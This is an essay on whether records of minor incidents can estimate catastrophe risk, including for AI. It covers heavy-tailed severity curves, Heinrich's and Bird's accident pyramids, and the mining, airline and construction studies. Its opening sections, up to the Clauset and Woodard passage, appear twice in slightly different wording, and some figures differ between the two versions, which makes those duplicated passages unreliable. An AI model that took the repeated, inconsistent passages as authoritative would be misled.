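# Can minor AI incidents tell us how likely a catastrophe is? Heavy-tailed severity and the limits of extrapolation

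## What would it take to learn about catastrophes from minor incidents?

Factories, airlines, hospitals and banks keep records of what goes wrong, and nearly every entry is small, such as a cut hand, a wrong dose that a nurse caught in time, or a duplicate payment. The people who keep these records use them mainly to find and repair faults. Many would also like to use them to estimate how likely a disaster is, because disasters are too rare to count and small failures are not. Whether this can work is an old question in industrial safety, insurance and the study of natural hazards, and the answer depends on whether small and large failures have some stable relation to each other.

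The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It held more than 1,000 entries by the time of *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI risks, but the record contains none of the events that people fear most, such as an AI-assisted biological attack with mass casualties. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues add in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that nobody has seriously imagined many of the harms that the most capable systems could cause.

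An incident is a recorded event in which a system caused harm or came close to causing it. Its severity is the size of the harm, measured in deaths, in money or on a rating scale. A catastrophe is an event far more severe than nearly everything else in the record. The term needs a stated threshold, and thresholds differ enormously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reserves "catastrophic" for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, uses $50 billion in losses to separate "normal" catastrophes from societal-scale ones.

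### How often, and how bad

The number of catastrophes to expect in a year is the product of two quantities:

yearly rate of events above x = (incidents per year) × P(X > x)

Here X is the severity of an incident and x is the chosen threshold. P(X > x) is the share of incidents more severe than x, and statisticians call it the survival function when they treat it as a function of x. If a system produces 1,000 incidents a year and one in 10,000 exceeds x, the rate is 0.1 a year, or one per decade on average.

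Insurers build the same separation into their models. The simplest version, which Carpenter and colleagues take as their starting point, assumes that events arrive at random at a constant average rate and that each causes a loss drawn independently from the same distribution. The total loss is the sum of these losses. For accidents, engineers use a graphical version called the FN curve, which shows the yearly probability of exceeding each number of deaths. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a page of an online textbook, builds one from two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a yearly probability of 1 in 100, and the other kills 100 and has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. Each contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year. Somebody who watched this system for twenty years would most likely see neither accident, and would have little chance of seeing the larger one, which accounts for half of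 the expected deaths.

The two factors can change separately. *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) reports that the number of deadly terrorist attacks worldwide rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share of attacks that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8% throughout. The number of attacks that severe therefore also rose about twentyfold, so in this case the total count was a fair guide to the danger, at least up to that severity.

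AI may be a case of the opposite kind. The incident count is exposure (the amount of use, such as hours worked, miles driven or queries answered) multiplied by incidents per unit of exposure. According to Trout and colleagues, an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while an index of usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The largest losses from single incidents appeared to rise over the same years. Trout and colleagues warn that the usage and incident data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. But if the figures are right, P(X > x) for large x probably rose by an unknown amount while incidents per unit of use fell, so nobody could work out the rate of very severe events from the total count and the count per use.

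### Two curves that agree on small incidents

What we can learn about catastrophes from minor incidents therefore depends almost entirely on the shape of P(X > x) for large x, which statisticians call the tail. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) illustrates light tails with human heights and heavy tails with city populations. The average American man is about 180 cm tall, and even the most extreme exceptions differ from that by only a factor of about two. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census, but that figure is useless for most purposes because a large part of the population lives in places several powers of ten larger.

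A distribution has a heavy tail if its survival function falls more slowly than any exponential curve. An exponential curve loses a fixed fraction of its height with every fixed step in severity. The best-known heavy tail is the power law, in which P(X > x) is proportional to 1/xᵃ. The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. (Many papers, including both of Clauset's, quote the exponent of the probability density instead, which is a + 1.)

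Take two severity curves that both start at 1, in whatever unit, and in which 10% of incidents exceed 10. One is a power law with a = 1, so that P(X > x) = 1/x. The other is an exponential. The shares of incidents above each severity are then:

| Severity x | Power law, a = 1 | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 77% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 10¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 10¹¹¹ |

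Under the exponential, the share of incidents above a given severity shrinks tenfold with every 9 units of severity, so it shrinks tenfold 111 times between 1 and 1,000. Under the power law, the share shrinks tenfold only when severity grows tenfold, which happens three times over the same range. At 1,000 incidents a year, the power law implies one incident with severity above 1,000 every year, while the exponential implies that such an incident will effectively never happen.

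On either curve, nine in ten incidents fall below 10, and in that range the two shares never differ by as much as a factor of two. An analyst with a long and exact record could still tell these two curves apart, but this is much harder with a short record or one that sorts harm into "minor" and "moderate". Clauset and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They drew samples from a power law, an exponential and a log-normal (a distribution in which the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve), and checked whether each sample was compatible with a power law. With 100 observations or fewer, their test typically did not rule out a power law for any of the three. Those observations must all lie in the tail, so incidents below the severity at which the power law begins do not count towards the 100.

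A heavy-tailed record can also look harmless for a long time. If 100 incidents come from the a = 1 curve, there is about a 90% chance that none exceeds 1,000. People can then mistake the worst event so far for the worst one possible. Carpenter and colleagues call this mistake the Lucretius problem, a name they take from the writer Nassim Taleb.

Calculating the average severity doesn't solve the problem either. The exponential curve in the example has a mean severity of about 4.9, which a few dozen incidents would be enough to estimate roughly. The power law with a = 1 has no finite mean. Severities between 1 and 10 add about 2.3 to it, and so does every further tenfold range, so the average of a growing record tends to keep rising, mostly in jumps when a large event arrives. The common definition of risk as probability times consequence gives a single expected value, so it is hard to apply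 here. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* also gives a more general definition from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who treat risk as a set of scenarios. That definition still works when the mean is infinite.

### From small events to large ones

Minor incidents are only weak evidence about the tail of the severity distribution, so any inference from them to catastrophes needs an assumption from outside the incident record. Analysts have used three kinds: a ratio between severity classes, a fitted curve, and a causal path.

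The simplest method is to use the ratio of minor events to severe ones. If a company has seen 1,000 minor injuries for every death, and it now records 500 minor injuries a year, it can expect a death about every two years. The famous example is the accident pyramid of industrial safety, which has many minor events at the base and a few deaths at the top. This method works only if the ratio is the same where it was measured and where it is applied. Preventing deaths by preventing minor injuries also requires the ratio to stay the same as the company reduces minor injuries. The method can't be used for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, because estimating the ratio requires some severe events.

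A fitted curve can extend past the largest event on record. The analyst chooses a mathematical form for the tail, estimates its parameters from the more severe incidents, and uses the curve to calculate P(X > x) at a severity that few or no incidents have reached. A power law is in effect a ratio rule with no upper limit. With a = 1, events above 100 are a tenth as common as events above 10, events above 1,000 are a tenth as common as events above 100, and so on. Clauset and Woodard's calculation for the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows how this works.

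Clauset and Woodard took 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007, leaving out the September 11 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people. They fitted a power law to the attacks with at least ten deaths, which gave any single deadly attack a chance of about 2.7 in 100,000 of reaching that size. Multiplying this by 13,274, as in the rate-times-severity formula, gives an expected 0.36 such attacks, or about a 30% chance of at least one over the period. A log-normal tail fitted the same data about equally well and gave 11%, and a power law whose starting point could vary gave 35%. Clauset and Woodard report the whole range without averaging the estimates.

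A threefold spread is, I think, modest by the standards of the table above, because the calculation did not extrapolate very far.

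## What would it take to learn about catastrophes from minor incidents?

Factories, airlines, hospitals and banks keep records of what goes wrong, and nearly every entry is minor, such as a cut hand, a duplicate payment, or a wrong dose that a nurse caught in time. The people who keep these records use them mainly to find and repair faults. Many would also like to use them to estimate how likely a disaster is, because small failures are common enough to count and disasters are not. People who work in industrial safety, insurance and the study of natural hazards have long asked whether this is possible. The answer depends on whether small and large failures are related in a stable way.

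According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, had more than 1,000 entries. The record doesn't include the events people fear most, such as an AI-assisted biological attack with mass casualties. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) adds that nobody has even seriously imagined many of the harms the most capable systems could cause.

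An incident is a recorded event in which a system caused harm or came close to causing it. Its severity is the size of the harm, measured in deaths, in money or on a rating scale. A catastrophe is an event far more severe than nearly everything else in the record. This definition needs a stated threshold to be useful, and thresholds differ widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reserves "catastrophic" for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI systems, use $50 billion in losses as the line between "normal" catastrophes and societal-scale ones.

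### How often, and how bad

The number of catastrophes to expect in a year is the product of two quantities:

yearly rate of events above x = (incidents per year) × P(X > x)

Here X is the severity of an incident and x is the chosen threshold. P(X > x), called the survival function, is the share of incidents more severe than x. If a system produces 1,000 incidents a year and one in 10,000 of them exceeds x, the rate is 0.1 a year, or one per decade on average.

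Insurers build the same separation into their models. In the simplest version, the starting point for Carpenter and colleagues, events arrive at random at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss drawn independently from one distribution. Engineers have a graphical version for accidents, the FN curve, which shows the yearly probability of exceeding each number of deaths. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a page of an online textbook, builds one from two possible accidents: one has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and kills 10 people, and the other has a 1 in 1,000 chance and kills 100. Each contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year. Over twenty years, an observer would most likely see no accident, and would have about a 2% chance of seeing the larger one, which accounts for half of the expected deaths.

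The rate of incidents and their severity can change independently. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, report that the number of deadly terrorist attacks worldwide rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share of attacks that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8%. There were therefore about twenty times as many attacks of that severity, and the total count was a fair guide to the danger, at least up to that severity.

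For AI, the incident count may be a poor guide. It is the product of exposure (the amount of use, such as hours worked, miles driven or queries answered) and incidents per unit of exposure. According to Trout and colleagues, an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while an index of usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Meanwhile, the largest losses from single incidents appear to have risen, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Trout and colleagues warn that the data behind the indices are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. If the figures are right, though, the total count rose, the count per use fell, and P(X > x) for large x probably rose by some unknown amount, so nobody could work out the rate of very severe events from the counts alone.

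### Two curves that agree on small incidents

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the shape of P(X > x) at high severities, which statisticians call the tail. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) illustrates the difference between light and heavy tails with heights and cities. The average American man is about 180 cm tall, and even the most extreme exceptions differ from that by only a factor of about two. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census, but that figure is useless for most purposes because a large part of the population lives in places several orders of magnitude larger.

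A distribution has a heavy tail if its survival function falls more slowly than any exponential curve. An exponential curve loses a fixed fraction of its height with every fixed step in severity. The best-known heavy tail is the power law, in which P(X > x) is proportional to 1/xᵃ. The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. (Many papers, including both of Clauset's, quote the exponent of the probability density instead, which is a + 1.)

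Take two severity curves that both start at 1, in whatever unit, and in which 10% of incidents exceed 10. One is a power law with a = 1, so that P(X > x) = 1/x. The other is an exponential. The shares of incidents above each severity are then:

| Severity x | Power law, a = 1 | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 77% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 10¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 10¹¹¹ |

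The exponential share shrinks tenfold with every 9 units of additional severity, which happens 111 times between 1 and 1,000. The power-law share shrinks tenfold only when severity grows tenfold, which happens three times over the same range. At 1,000 incidents a year, the power law implies about one event with severity above 1,000 every year, while the exponential implies that such an event will practically never happen.

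Nine incidents in ten fall below 10 on either curve, and in that region the two shares never differ by as much as a factor of two. An analyst with a long, exact record could still tell these particular curves apart, but this is much harder with a short record or one that sorts harm into "minor" and "moderate". Clauset and colleagues drew artificial samples from a power law, an exponential and a log-normal (a distribution in which the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve), then tested whether each sample was compatible with a power law. With 100 observations or fewer, their test typically did not rule out a power law for any of the three. Only incidents in the tail, above the severity at which the power law begins, count towards those observations.

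A heavy-tailed record can also look harmless for a long time. If 100 incidents come from the a = 1 curve, the chance that none exceeds 1,000 is about 90%. Such a record can lead people to mistake the worst event so far for the worst one possible. Carpenter and colleagues call this mistake the Lucretius problem, a name they borrow from the writer Nassim Taleb.

Using average severity doesn't solve the problem either. The exponential curve in the example has a mean severity of about 4.9, which a few dozen incidents would be enough to estimate roughly. The power law with a = 1 has no finite mean. Each tenfold range of severity, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, contributes about 2.3 to the mean, and there is no limit to the number of ranges. The average of a growing record therefore tends to rise, mostly in jumps when a large event occurs. This is a problem for the common definition of risk as probability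 times consequence, which gives a single expected value. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* also includes a more general definition from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), which treats risk as a set of scenarios and still works when the mean is infinite.

### From small events to large ones

Small incidents constrain the tail only weakly, so any inference from them to catastrophes needs an assumption from outside the incident record. Analysts have used three kinds of assumption: a ratio between severity classes, a fitted curve, and a causal path.

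The simplest way to estimate how often catastrophes will happen is to assume a fixed ratio of minor incidents to catastrophes. If a company has seen 1,000 minor injuries for every death, and it now records 500 minor injuries a year, it can expect a death about every two years. The famous example is the accident pyramid of industrial safety, which has many minor events at the base and a few deaths at the top. The arithmetic works only if the ratio is the same where it is applied as where it was measured. A company that hopes to prevent deaths by preventing minor injuries also needs the ratio to stay the same as it reduces those injuries. Estimating the ratio requires some events of the more severe kind, so this method can't be used for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

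A curve fitted to past incidents can be used to estimate the probability of events larger than any on record. The analyst chooses a mathematical form for the tail, estimates its parameters from the more severe incidents, and calculates P(X > x) at a severity that few or no incidents have reached. Under a power law with a = 1, events above 100 are a tenth as common as events above 10, events above 1,000 are a tenth as common as events above 100, and so on without an upper limit. Clauset and Woodard applied this method to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

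Clauset and Woodard studied 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007, leaving the September 11 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people, out of the fit. A power law fitted to the attacks with at least ten deaths implied that any one deadly attack had about a 2.7 in 100,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. Multiplying this by the number of attacks, as in the rate-times-severity formula, gives 0.36 expected events, or about a 30% chance of at least one over the period. A log-normal tail, which the data could not rule out, gave 11%, and a power law with a variable starting point gave 35%. Clauset and Woodard report the whole range without averaging it.

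That spread is small compared with the one in the table above, partly because the extrapolation was short. The largest attack left in the data killed about 500 people, so the curve had to hold for only another factor of five or six. Extrapolating from an incident with one death to the death of 10% of humanity would require it to hold over a factor of about 800 million.

Forecasting from such a curve also requires assuming that the process is stationary, meaning that its rate and severity distribution do not change over time. Clauset and Woodard call this a strong assumption and doubt that it holds in the long term, since technology, population and politics all change. The same processes must also produce both the small and the large events. Clauset and Woodard think their result makes this plausible for terrorism, but the assumption could easily fail elsewhere. *Threshold Crossings as Tail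 Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses mathematically how an AI system near a critical threshold might jump into a different regime, causing heavy-tailed damage. If real systems behave like that, even many incidents from well below the threshold carry little information about losses above it.

Analysts can also estimate the risk by tracing a causal path to the catastrophe, without using a severity curve. They list the steps that would lead to it, then look for events that completed some of them. These events are called precursors, and many are also near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs. On one of them, only one of the four safety mechanisms still prevented an explosion. The incident does not belong at the bottom of a severity scale just because the bomb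 did no damage. To estimate how often a catastrophe will happen, analysts multiply the rate of precursors by the chance that the remaining barriers also fail. If a plant has two precursors a year and its last barrier fails one time in 500, a disaster should happen about once every 250 years on average.

This approach can work with a handful of events, and for a catastrophe that has never occurred, but it requires a lot of knowledge. The small events must lie on a path to the catastrophe (a cut hand is not on a path to a nuclear explosion), and the analyst must estimate how likely the barriers that have so far held are to fail, including the chance that one cause disables several at once. Someone must also have thought of the path. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. A causal estimate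 leaves out the last group, so even if every probability is right, it gives only a lower bound on the total risk.

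## Does the accident pyramid hold?

The accident pyramid began as a claim about American workplaces in the 1920s. Herbert William Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. These ratios form a survival function with only three steps, which gives the share of accidents at or above each level of severity. About 9% of accidents cause at least a minor injury, and 0.3% cause a major one.

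Safety managers have drawn three conclusions from the pyramid: that the ratio is roughly constant, that minor and severe accidents have the same causes, and that preventing minor accidents prevents a proportional share of severe ones. Any one of these can be true without the others, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three. For example, a large factory has more cut fingers and more deaths than a small one, so cut fingers will predict deaths across factories even if preventing the cuts prevents no deaths.

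### Where the ratios came from

Nobody can check how Heinrich got his numbers, because his files no longer exist. According to the trade-magazine article *Examining the foundation* (Safety+Health), he reviewed 75,000 cases for the book, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) puts the number of incidents he analysed at about 50,000. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises*, a paper on foundry explosions, gives 550,000 accidents, of which 1,666 caused death or major injury, 48,334 caused minor injury and the rest caused none. The 50,000 and the 550,000 would agree if the smaller figure counted only injuries. But dividing 50,000 in the ratio 1 to 29 gives almost exactly 1,666 and 48,334, so somebody may have calculated the counts from the ratio.

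The 300 is probably the weakest of the three numbers, because insurers hear about accidents that injure people but have much less reason to record those that don't. Rebbitt (2014) also points out in *Pyramid Power* that Heinrich's definitions of major and minor injury are unclear. Safety+Health adds that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why.

Frank Bird, another safety specialist, repeated the exercise in the 1960s with far more data, about 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies. His ratios, usually dated 1969, are 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 accidents with no injury or damage for each serious injury. Later writers don't agree on what his layers contain. In the version of the pyramid that Rebbitt reproduces, the 30 are "near misses" and the 600 are "incidents". *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their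 Graphical Representations Can Guide* calls the 600 "unsafe acts", which need not be accidents. Anyone applying Bird's ratio to a new set of records has to decide what to count, and the result will depend heavily on that choice.

### The ratio is not constant

Rebbitt sets Heinrich's and Bird's figures beside two British studies from the 1970s. Fletcher studied 50 plants in 12 countries, all owned by one multinational company, and Tye studied reports from 2,000 enterprises.

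| | Most severe class | Minor injury | First aid only | Property damage | No injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heinrich, 1931 | 1 major injury | 29 | – | – | 300 |
| Bird, 1969 | 1 major injury | 10 | – | 30 | 600 |
| Fletcher, 1972 | 1 major injury | 19 | – | – | 175 (includes damage) |
| Tye, 1975 | 1 death | 3 | 50 | 80 | 400 |

Some of this variation comes only from definitions. Tye's top layer is deaths, and he counts first-aid cases separately. But the ratio also changes within a single data source. Estimates from Britain's Labour Force Survey give 280 major injuries and 1,975 minor ones for each death in 1990, and 207 and 2,754 in 1995–96. The number of minor injuries per major injury rose from about 7 to about 13 in some five years. An analyst who used the 1990 ratio to predict major injuries from minor ones in 1995–96 would have predicted almost twice the actual number.

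Industries differ far more than that. For each injury serious enough that the employer had to report it, British investigators counted 48 non-injury accidents in food manufacture, 126 in oil production, 195 in a hospital and 3,569 in construction. Rebbitt concludes that no universal pyramid exists and that each company should build one from its own records. This is a reasonable way to monitor a safety programme, since a sudden change in the ratio may mean that people have stopped reporting something. But it doesn't help much with predicting deaths, because few companies have enough of them to estimate a ratio.

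In aviation, the ratio changed even more over time. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) reports that between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, incidents and accidents per 100,000 flights doubled for the major US domestic airlines, while a passenger's risk of death fell by a factor of three. The risk of death per recorded event therefore fell about sixfold. Some of the doubling may reflect better reporting, but anyone relying on the count would have concluded that flying was becoming more dangerous.

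### Do minor accidents predict deaths?

Minor accidents and deaths can be connected even if the ratio between them varies. The best test of this comes from American mines. Yorio and Moore, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), examined whether a mine's less severe incidents in one year predicted a fatal accident there the next. They used records that mine operators must file with the federal mine safety regulator, covering 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. The data included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one fatal accident in a year.

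Mines that had a fatality had averaged 5.5 injuries with lost or restricted workdays the year before, compared with 0.5 at other mines. Much of this gap arose because the mines with fatalities were larger. Per 200,000 hours worked, the figures were 3.6 and 1.7. The gap was proportionally larger for near misses, which here means reportable events without an injury, at 1.2 and 0.2 per 200,000 hours.

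Yorio and Moore then estimated how much each additional incident raised the odds of a fatal accident in the following year. They did this once for each type of incident alone, and once for all types together with a control for hours worked:

| One more of these in the previous year | Odds of a fatal year multiply by | With controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
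| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The most severe incidents are the best predictors of deaths and near misses are the weakest, which fits the pyramid, but the middle layers don't follow the pattern. Without statistical controls, injuries that caused no missed workdays predicted deaths better than injuries that did. With controls, neither kind detectably predicted deaths.

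The pyramid looks better when mines are grouped by total workdays lost. Compared with mines that lost none, the odds of a fatal year were 2.55 times as high for mines that lost 1 to 16 days, 6.30 times for 17 to 100 days, and 17.34 times for more than 100 days. Controlling for hours worked reduces these multiples to 0.95 (not significant), 1.75 and 2.69. Yorio and Moore chose the cut-offs after trying several groupings on the same data, which tends to make a pattern look cleaner than it is. Still, the 2.69-fold difference that remains after adjusting for hours worked is worth taking seriously.

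The study doesn't yield a usable ratio. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one disabling injury, which appears to come from dividing 6.63 by 0.08. But odds ratios multiply, so about 25 near misses would raise the odds as much as one disabling injury, or about 16 in the model with controls. They themselves conclude that there is no fixed ratio, and that a mine which reduces its minor incidents should expect deaths to fall by "an unknown proportion". Even this goes a little beyond the evidence, since they compared mines with different records and did not isolate what happens when a particular mine reduces its incidents.

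The study is also limited as a guide to predicting catastrophes, because Yorio and Moore recorded only whether a mine had a fatal accident in a given year. The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine, which killed 29 people, therefore counts the same as an accident with one death. They did this to prevent a single disaster from dominating the results. As a result, the study tests whether minor incidents predict that a fatal accident will happen, but not whether they predict how many people it will kill.

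The evidence from airlines points the other way, though it is much more limited. Barnett and Wang studied the major US jet carriers from January 1990 to March 1996, comparing each one's rate of non-fatal events with its passengers' risk of death on a randomly chosen flight. The correlation was −0.10 for minor incidents, −0.29 for non-fatal accidents and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents. It would be positive if non-fatal events were a good warning of fatal ones, but airlines with more non-fatal events had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of death.

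The correlations support Barnett and Wang's practical conclusion that non-fatal events are no use for ranking airlines by the risk of dying, but they don't show that incidents make an airline safer. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that differences in death risk between carriers are mostly luck. In a closely related comparison of the large national carriers, Barnett and Wang counted 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million flights from 1987 to 1996. With each accident weighted by the share of passengers who died, USAir accounted for just over half of the total, yet they calculate that chance alone would give some airline a share that large about one time in nine. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the other airlines'. No incident rate could correlate strongly with death risks this unstable, even if incidents and deaths really were linked.

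*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) also found no detectable association between changes in the injury rate and deaths, this time in construction. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of work-related injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, or about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Ten companies supplied monthly counts of recordable injuries, deaths and hours over 15 years. Hallowell and colleagues reported a total of 3.26 trillion hours worked, but that would require over 100 million full-time workers throughout the 15 years, so the figure is probably wrong by a large factor.

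They infer that recordable injuries and deaths "occur for different reasons". A null result from ten companies can't establish that. Yorio and Moore also analyzed monthly data from their thousands of mines, and every effect disappeared there too, because nearly all the monthly counts were zero. So a real relationship can be undetectable in monthly data and appear only in data from many sites and years. The two studies are compatible if some sites are persistently more dangerous than others and the monthly changes at any one site are mostly chance.

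### Which small accidents could have killed someone?

The mining records also make it possible to compare causes. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, list the ten most common causes of each class of incident over the same 13 years. The table below shows the six that matter most here, with a dash where a cause is not among the ten:

| Cause | Deaths | Permanent disability | Lost or restricted days | Near misses |
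| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powered haulage | 29% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 19% | 24% | 11% | – |
| Slip or fall | 10% | 3% | 25% | – |
| Dust explosion | 9% | – | – | 4% |
| Roof fall | 9% | 2% | 3% | 73% |
| Handling material | – | 46% | 34% | – |

The claim that severe and minor accidents share causes is partly true in mining, where machinery and powered haulage (vehicles and conveyors that move rock, equipment or people) cause both deaths and injuries. But handling materials, the most common cause of injury, accounts for a third of lost-time injuries and at most 1.3% of deaths, so eliminating these accidents would prevent almost no deaths.

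About three-quarters of the near misses were falls of rock from the roof or face, any of which, as Yorio and Moore note, could easily have killed somebody. This probably helps explain why near misses still predicted deaths after the controls were added, when ordinary injuries did not. The regulator requires mines to report only certain kinds of injury-free event, such as explosions, floods, hoist failures and roof falls, and it chose them because they are dangerous. They are closer to precursors than to the 300 harmless accidents at the base of Heinrich's pyramid. But the list doesn't include a truck almost running someone over, so the biggest cause of death barely appears among the near misses.

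People in other industries have noticed the same mismatch. Michael Taubitz, a global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, told Safety+Health magazine that the exposures behind the company's deaths had nothing to do with sprains, strains or other reportable injuries. Senior managers' belief in Heinrich's triangle was a major obstacle when he and his colleagues raised this with them.

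Academic studies disagree about whether minor and severe accidents have the same causes. Yorio and Moore cite research by Saloniemi and Oksanen that found distinct causes for accidents of different severity, and a study of British railways by Wright and van der Schaaf that found consistent ones. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a cause. A strained back and a collapsed roof have little in common physically, but an understaffed shift could contribute to both. Fixing a general cause like understaffing should reduce both kinds of accident, whereas training workers to lift safely would not prevent roof collapses.

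### Does preventing minor accidents prevent severe ones?

Suppose a company has two hazards. Over some period, manual handling of boxes causes 1,000 minor injuries and 1 serious one, while work at height causes 20 minor injuries and 10 serious ones. The company's records show 1,020 minor injuries and 11 serious ones in total. That is about 93 minor injuries for each serious one, which fits the shape of an accident pyramid.

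| | Minor injuries | Serious injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 1,020 | 11 |
| After halving hazard A | 520 (−49%) | 10.5 (−5%) |
| After halving hazard B | 1,010 (−1%) | 6 (−45%) |

A manager who wants to reduce the injury count will work on hazard A. According to the ratio of 93 to 1, preventing 500 minor injuries should prevent more than five serious ones, but here it prevents only half of one. Halving hazard B would prevent five serious injuries, though anyone watching only the injury count would think the effort had failed.

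The ratio can still be useful for prediction in this company. If it opens a second site with the same mix of work, both kinds of injury should double, and a larger site will have more of both than a smaller one. The ratio becomes less reliable when the company changes the mix, as it does with a programme against the most common accidents. So Yorio and Moore can be right that mines with more injuries have more fatal accidents, even if a campaign against minor injuries has little effect on deaths.

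Trends in the United States resemble the result of halving hazard A. The Construction Safety Research Alliance's *Safety in the Boardroom* reports that the rate of recordable injuries has declined across industries while the death rate has stayed roughly flat for over a decade, at an average of 14 worker deaths a day. (Hallowell directs the alliance, so this source is not independent.) Rebbitt describes the same divergence since the 1990s and cites a study by Mendeloff and Burns, which found that, in construction, US states with low non-fatal injury rates tended to have high death rates.

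Poor reporting is a plausible alternative explanation, and according to Rebbitt it is the usual one. A death is hard to hide, but a supervisor can easily leave a cut hand out of the record. Companies also have reason to want a low count, because clients use TRIR to choose contractors and boards use it to judge managers. If underreporting explains the trends, minor injuries may have fallen less than the recorded count has, and the flat death rate is weaker evidence against the pyramid. The recorded count would still be no better a guide to deaths.

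Fred Manuele, a devoted follower of Heinrich into the 1960s, became the pyramid's most prominent critic. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) calls it a myth that reducing the frequency of accidents brings an equivalent reduction in severe injuries. (The other myth he disputes is Heinrich's claim that unsafe acts by workers cause 88% of accidents.) He objects that nobody can check the original data, that a ratio from the 1920s may not apply to modern work, and that severe accidents often happen without warning from minor ones. He worries most that companies that believe in the ratio spend their money on frequent small accidents and neglect the rare fatal ones. James Howe, a former safety official of the United Auto Workers, told Safety+Health that some companies with award-winning injury rates had suffered some of the worst catastrophes. The usual examples are the Texas City refinery explosion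 and the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

Heinrich's defenders mostly reply that his critics take the numbers too literally. Bob LoMastro, a safety trainer, argues that the triangle was meant to show that most big accidents are preceded by warnings, in the form of hazards that somebody could have corrected. In a direct reply to Manuele in 2012, Paul Difford argued that no research shows Heinrich was wrong. This is a weak defence of the ratio, because Heinrich's data have disappeared and nobody can show that he was right either. Difford also abandons most of what safety managers use the pyramid for. According to Rebbitt's summary, he doubts that reducing minor injuries reduces major ones in proportion, that all accidents have common causes, or that a universal ratio would apply to any particular company. He still defends Heinrich's advice to look for common causes when investigating accidents,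 which is sensible whether or not the pyramid holds.

### How much does an injury count vary by chance?

Even if the ratio were constant and the causes identical, most workplaces have too few injuries to measure their own rate. The standard model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If a site expects λ injuries in a year, the probability that it records exactly N is

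P(N) = λᴺ e^(−λ) / N!

For a site that averages 5 injuries a year, this model gives a 98% chance of between 1 and 10 injuries in any one year. Even if the work stays equally dangerous, the site will have two or fewer injuries about one year in eight, and eight or more slightly more often. A manager could easily get a bonus one year and face an inquiry the next without running the site any differently. The real spread is probably somewhat wider, because the model assumes that injuries are independent, and one accident can injure several people.

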